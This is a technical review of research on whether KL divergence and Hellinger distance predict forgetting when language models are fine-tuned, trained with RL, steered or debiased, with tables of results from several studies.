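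In one set of experiments, KL divergence closely predicted how much a model forgot. The relationship was weaker in later tests, and in some comparisons the model with the larger divergence forgot less.

### Evidence for a close link

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

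Both methods taught the new tasks, but fine-tuning harmed the old abilities much more. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the harm regardless of the training method, and settled on KL(original‖modified), averaged over inputs from the new task. Computing it requires no text from the old tasks.

Most of their evidence comes from a toy task, because they needed hundreds of runs. A small network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained further on the digits alone, where its answer only had to match the digit in being odd or even, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

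In this task, very different predictions can all be fully correct. Suppose the original network divides its probability equally among the five even digits:

| Prediction for a picture of an even digit | KL(original‖modified) | H² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 (original) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.485 each for 0 and 4, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.96 for 0, 0.01 for each of the others | 2.08 | 0.38 |

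The last two rows imitate the two labelling schemes the researchers used for fine-tuning. One labelled every even digit 0, and the other chose between 0 and 4 at random.

The results for RL and both labelling schemes fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

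Researchers have also changed the divergence deliberately, which is a stronger test than a correlation. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of a related training method, takes the three-part split described earlier for group words and applies it to correct and wrong answers. One part depends only on the success rates. For example, raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent requires a divergence of at least 0.51 nats. The other two parts are avoidable, since they are zero if the model keeps the original proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones.

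For the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues generated labels that kept the original proportions among the correct digits. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the harm from fine-tuning depends heavily on the choice of labels. However, the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of KL divergence, because changing the labels also changes the network's weight updates.

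The researchers compared KL with other possible predictors, again in the toy task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖modified) | 0.96 |
| KL(modified‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between the predictions | 0.56 |
| Size of the change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activity, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

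The paper concludes that no other measure came close to KL(original‖modified) in predicting lost abilities, but KL(modified‖original) was only 0.03 behind. The table doesn't include Hellinger distance, and the ranking could be different for language models.

The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, but others have started to rely on the link. *GFT* (2026), which introduces another training method, uses average KL divergence on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, alongside benchmark scores. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the link in its theory.

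### Weaker and reversed links

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but in their experiments KL divergence predicted the amount of forgetting less well. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an equation that reaches a target number. After each run, they measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

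They also estimated KL(original‖modified) for two small models, using 100 evaluation examples. In the table below, "own answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and "borrowed answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers from a much larger model. Each cell gives the KL divergence, then the percentage points of accuracy lost on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Own answers | Borrowed answers | RL |
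|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

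Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and lost accuracy is 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). Much of this comes from the RL runs, which have the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every row. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.37. In four of the six rows, the fine-tuned model with the larger divergence lost less accuracy than the other.

Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Llama improved slightly on other tasks after RL on Countdown, despite a divergence of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after fine-tuning on general knowledge, with a divergence of only 3.0. Differences in answer length may be part of the problem. Values in the hundreds must be totals for whole answers, not averages per token, so a task with longer answers will tend to have a larger divergence even if each token changes by the same amount.

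Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used KL divergence per token, which avoids that problem. They trained models on invented news stories or biomedical texts that contained new knowledge. Their method, context distillation, trains a model to predict a sentence without its preceding text as well as the original model does with that text. To check whether KL predicts forgetting, they measured it on the training documents for several training methods and compared it with the accuracy lost on two skills. A positive correlation means a larger divergence went with more forgetting.

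| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations are positive for the news stories, but three of the four are negative for the biomedical texts. Each uses only six data points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of these is. The results do not confirm a strong link, but they are far too noisy to show that the link reverses for biomedical texts.

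The training method can also matter more than the toy task's single curve suggests. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with RL and with evolution strategies, which randomly change all the weights, test the altered copies and move the model towards the better ones. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, fell as KL divergence grew under evolution strategies but stayed stable under RL, even over a wider range of KL values.

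### Why the results differ

All these correlations use KL divergence on text from the new task, and the study by Chen and colleagues appears to do the same. Some of that divergence comes from learning the task, so a model that learns more may diverge more without having changed more elsewhere. To reduce this problem, *Denser ≠ Better* applies its assumed link only to models with the same success rate on the new task.

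Divergence on text from the old tasks is a more direct measure of lost abilities. The guarantee for bounded scores, for example, covers only the prompts used to measure the divergence. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on text resembling the original training data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on such text. A penalty was less dependable when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on new documents. After training on the news stories, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it.

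The word "divergence" can refer to different comparisons. Khan and colleagues link forgetting to the divergence between a model and its fixed training answers, which they estimate from the model's loss on held-out examples. In one fine-tuning run on mathematics, this estimate fell for the first 1,000 steps and then rose. Accuracy on separate science questions dropped from 66.9 to 52.3 percent by step 1,000 and fell another 7 points afterwards, so about two thirds of the forgetting happened while the estimated divergence was falling.

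The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested 48 fine-tuning settings and found that most produced a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Above 0.3, the models' helpfulness scores collapsed. If damage usually begins near a threshold, a study may find no correlation when all its models are below the threshold, but a strong correlation when it includes models on both sides. The 0.3 threshold probably won't carry over to other models and texts, since KL values vary widely even for compressed models.

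A changed prediction can be better, worse or neither. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning changed 32.8 percent of a Llama 2 chat model's answers on one test but lowered its accuracy only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent.

Some abilities improve while others decline. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the news stories, its instruction-following score fell from 85.5 to 75.5, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 47.4 to 53.9. They think fine-tuning partly undoes the later stages of a model's original training, which teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The version of Qwen3-8B from before those stages had scored 56.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, so becoming more like that version would help on that test.

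In three of the four models, fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had gained most from the later stages of training, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. These are much stronger than any of the correlations with KL divergence, but each covers only seven skills. For Qwen3-8B the correlation was only 0.56, about as strong as the strongest ones with KL. How much a skill gained in those later stages may therefore predict the damage to it better than the overall size of the change does.

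### Which behaviour changes, and in which direction

KL divergence and H² are never negative, so neither can show the direction of a change. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time. One edit raises the refusal rate to 70 percent, and another lowers it to 30 percent. If we classify responses only as refusals or non-refusals, both edits have a KL(original‖modified) of 0.087 nats and an H² of 0.021, even though they change the model's caution in opposite directions.

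*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes separately for 67 behaviours. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state while it generates text, to strengthen or weaken one behaviour, such as thoroughness. It resembles projection-based debiasing, which removes a component from the internal state instead of adding a vector.

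The researchers built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 respectively. They tried each vector at five strengths on prompts that included coding problems, emotional complaints and borderline safety requests. Another model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

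Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Some vectors affected far more behaviours than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9.

The effects between two behaviours often depended on which one the researchers steered. Making Gemma-3-4B more thorough also made it disclose uncertainty more often, but making it disclose uncertainty more often made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18 to 26 percent of the time.

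This asymmetry is a problem for the common shortcut of predicting side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which measures how closely their directions match. The similarity of A to B always equals that of B to A, so it can't predict both effects when A's effect on B is the opposite of B's effect on A. Cosine similarity accounted for at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative version reached 23 percent. Similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict how much a steering vector would change refusals.

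Ong and colleagues had more success when they predicted size and direction separately. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours are easy to disturb with any steering vector. The direction depended on the combination of vector and behaviour. Their forecasting method uses only ordinary, unsteered text to estimate how a steering vector will alter the model's later layers. For the 10 percent of effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

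The study didn't measure KL divergence or Hellinger distance, so it can't show how well either would have predicted these effects. About 64 percent of the variation came from one broad pattern, a trade-off between detailed and brief answers. An overall figure would combine this pattern with other changes, so a model that became more talkative could have a large divergence that hid a smaller change in its safety behaviour.

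### Evidence from debiased models

In debiasing by further training, as in the fine-tuning experiments, the same weights produce predictions about many subjects, so training on sentences about gender can affect answers about chemistry. The distinction between necessary and avoidable divergence also applies to debiasing. Two debiased models should have the same remaining group gap when their divergences are compared, just as two fine-tuned models should have the same success rate on the new task.

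The close fit between KL divergence and forgetting is less likely to carry over to debiasing. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence where the model was supposed to change, which in debiasing would mean group contexts, while the check for collateral change uses unrelated contexts. Debiasing also tends to use small sets of short sentences, and projection doesn't train the model further, so the relationship could have a different shape or not exist.

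A literature search found no study that tests whether the divergence between a model before and after debiasing predicts its loss of task performance. The closest is *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024), which compared debiasing by fine-tuning with debiasing by instructions or examples in the prompt. After matching the methods on bias reduction, it found that fine-tuning caused larger losses on other tasks. It also reports the cosine similarity between the output states of the original and debiased models, which compares internal vectors rather than next-token distributions.

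*The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) argues that standard tests underestimate how much debiasing harms task performance. It tests BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, after debiasing and reports the losses separately for test examples containing female, male and occupational words. An average over a whole benchmark can hide losses on these examples if they are only a small part of it.

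The search also found no study that compares Hellinger distance with KL divergence as a predictor of lost abilities. The two should predict about equally well after small changes, when KL is close to four times H², but they could differ after large ones. In the toy task, total variation, which like H² has an upper limit, predicted forgetting less well than KL. But total variation gives less weight to rare outcomes than H² does, so this result doesn't establish how well H² would predict forgetting.

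A first test could use Chand and colleagues' experiments, which already cover a range of debiasing methods and models. Many of the debiased models lost language modelling ability. For each experiment, researchers could run the original and debiased models on the same unrelated text and compute KL in both directions and H². They could then check which of these three measures best predicts the losses on separate tasks, ideally within each debiasing method as well as across all of them.
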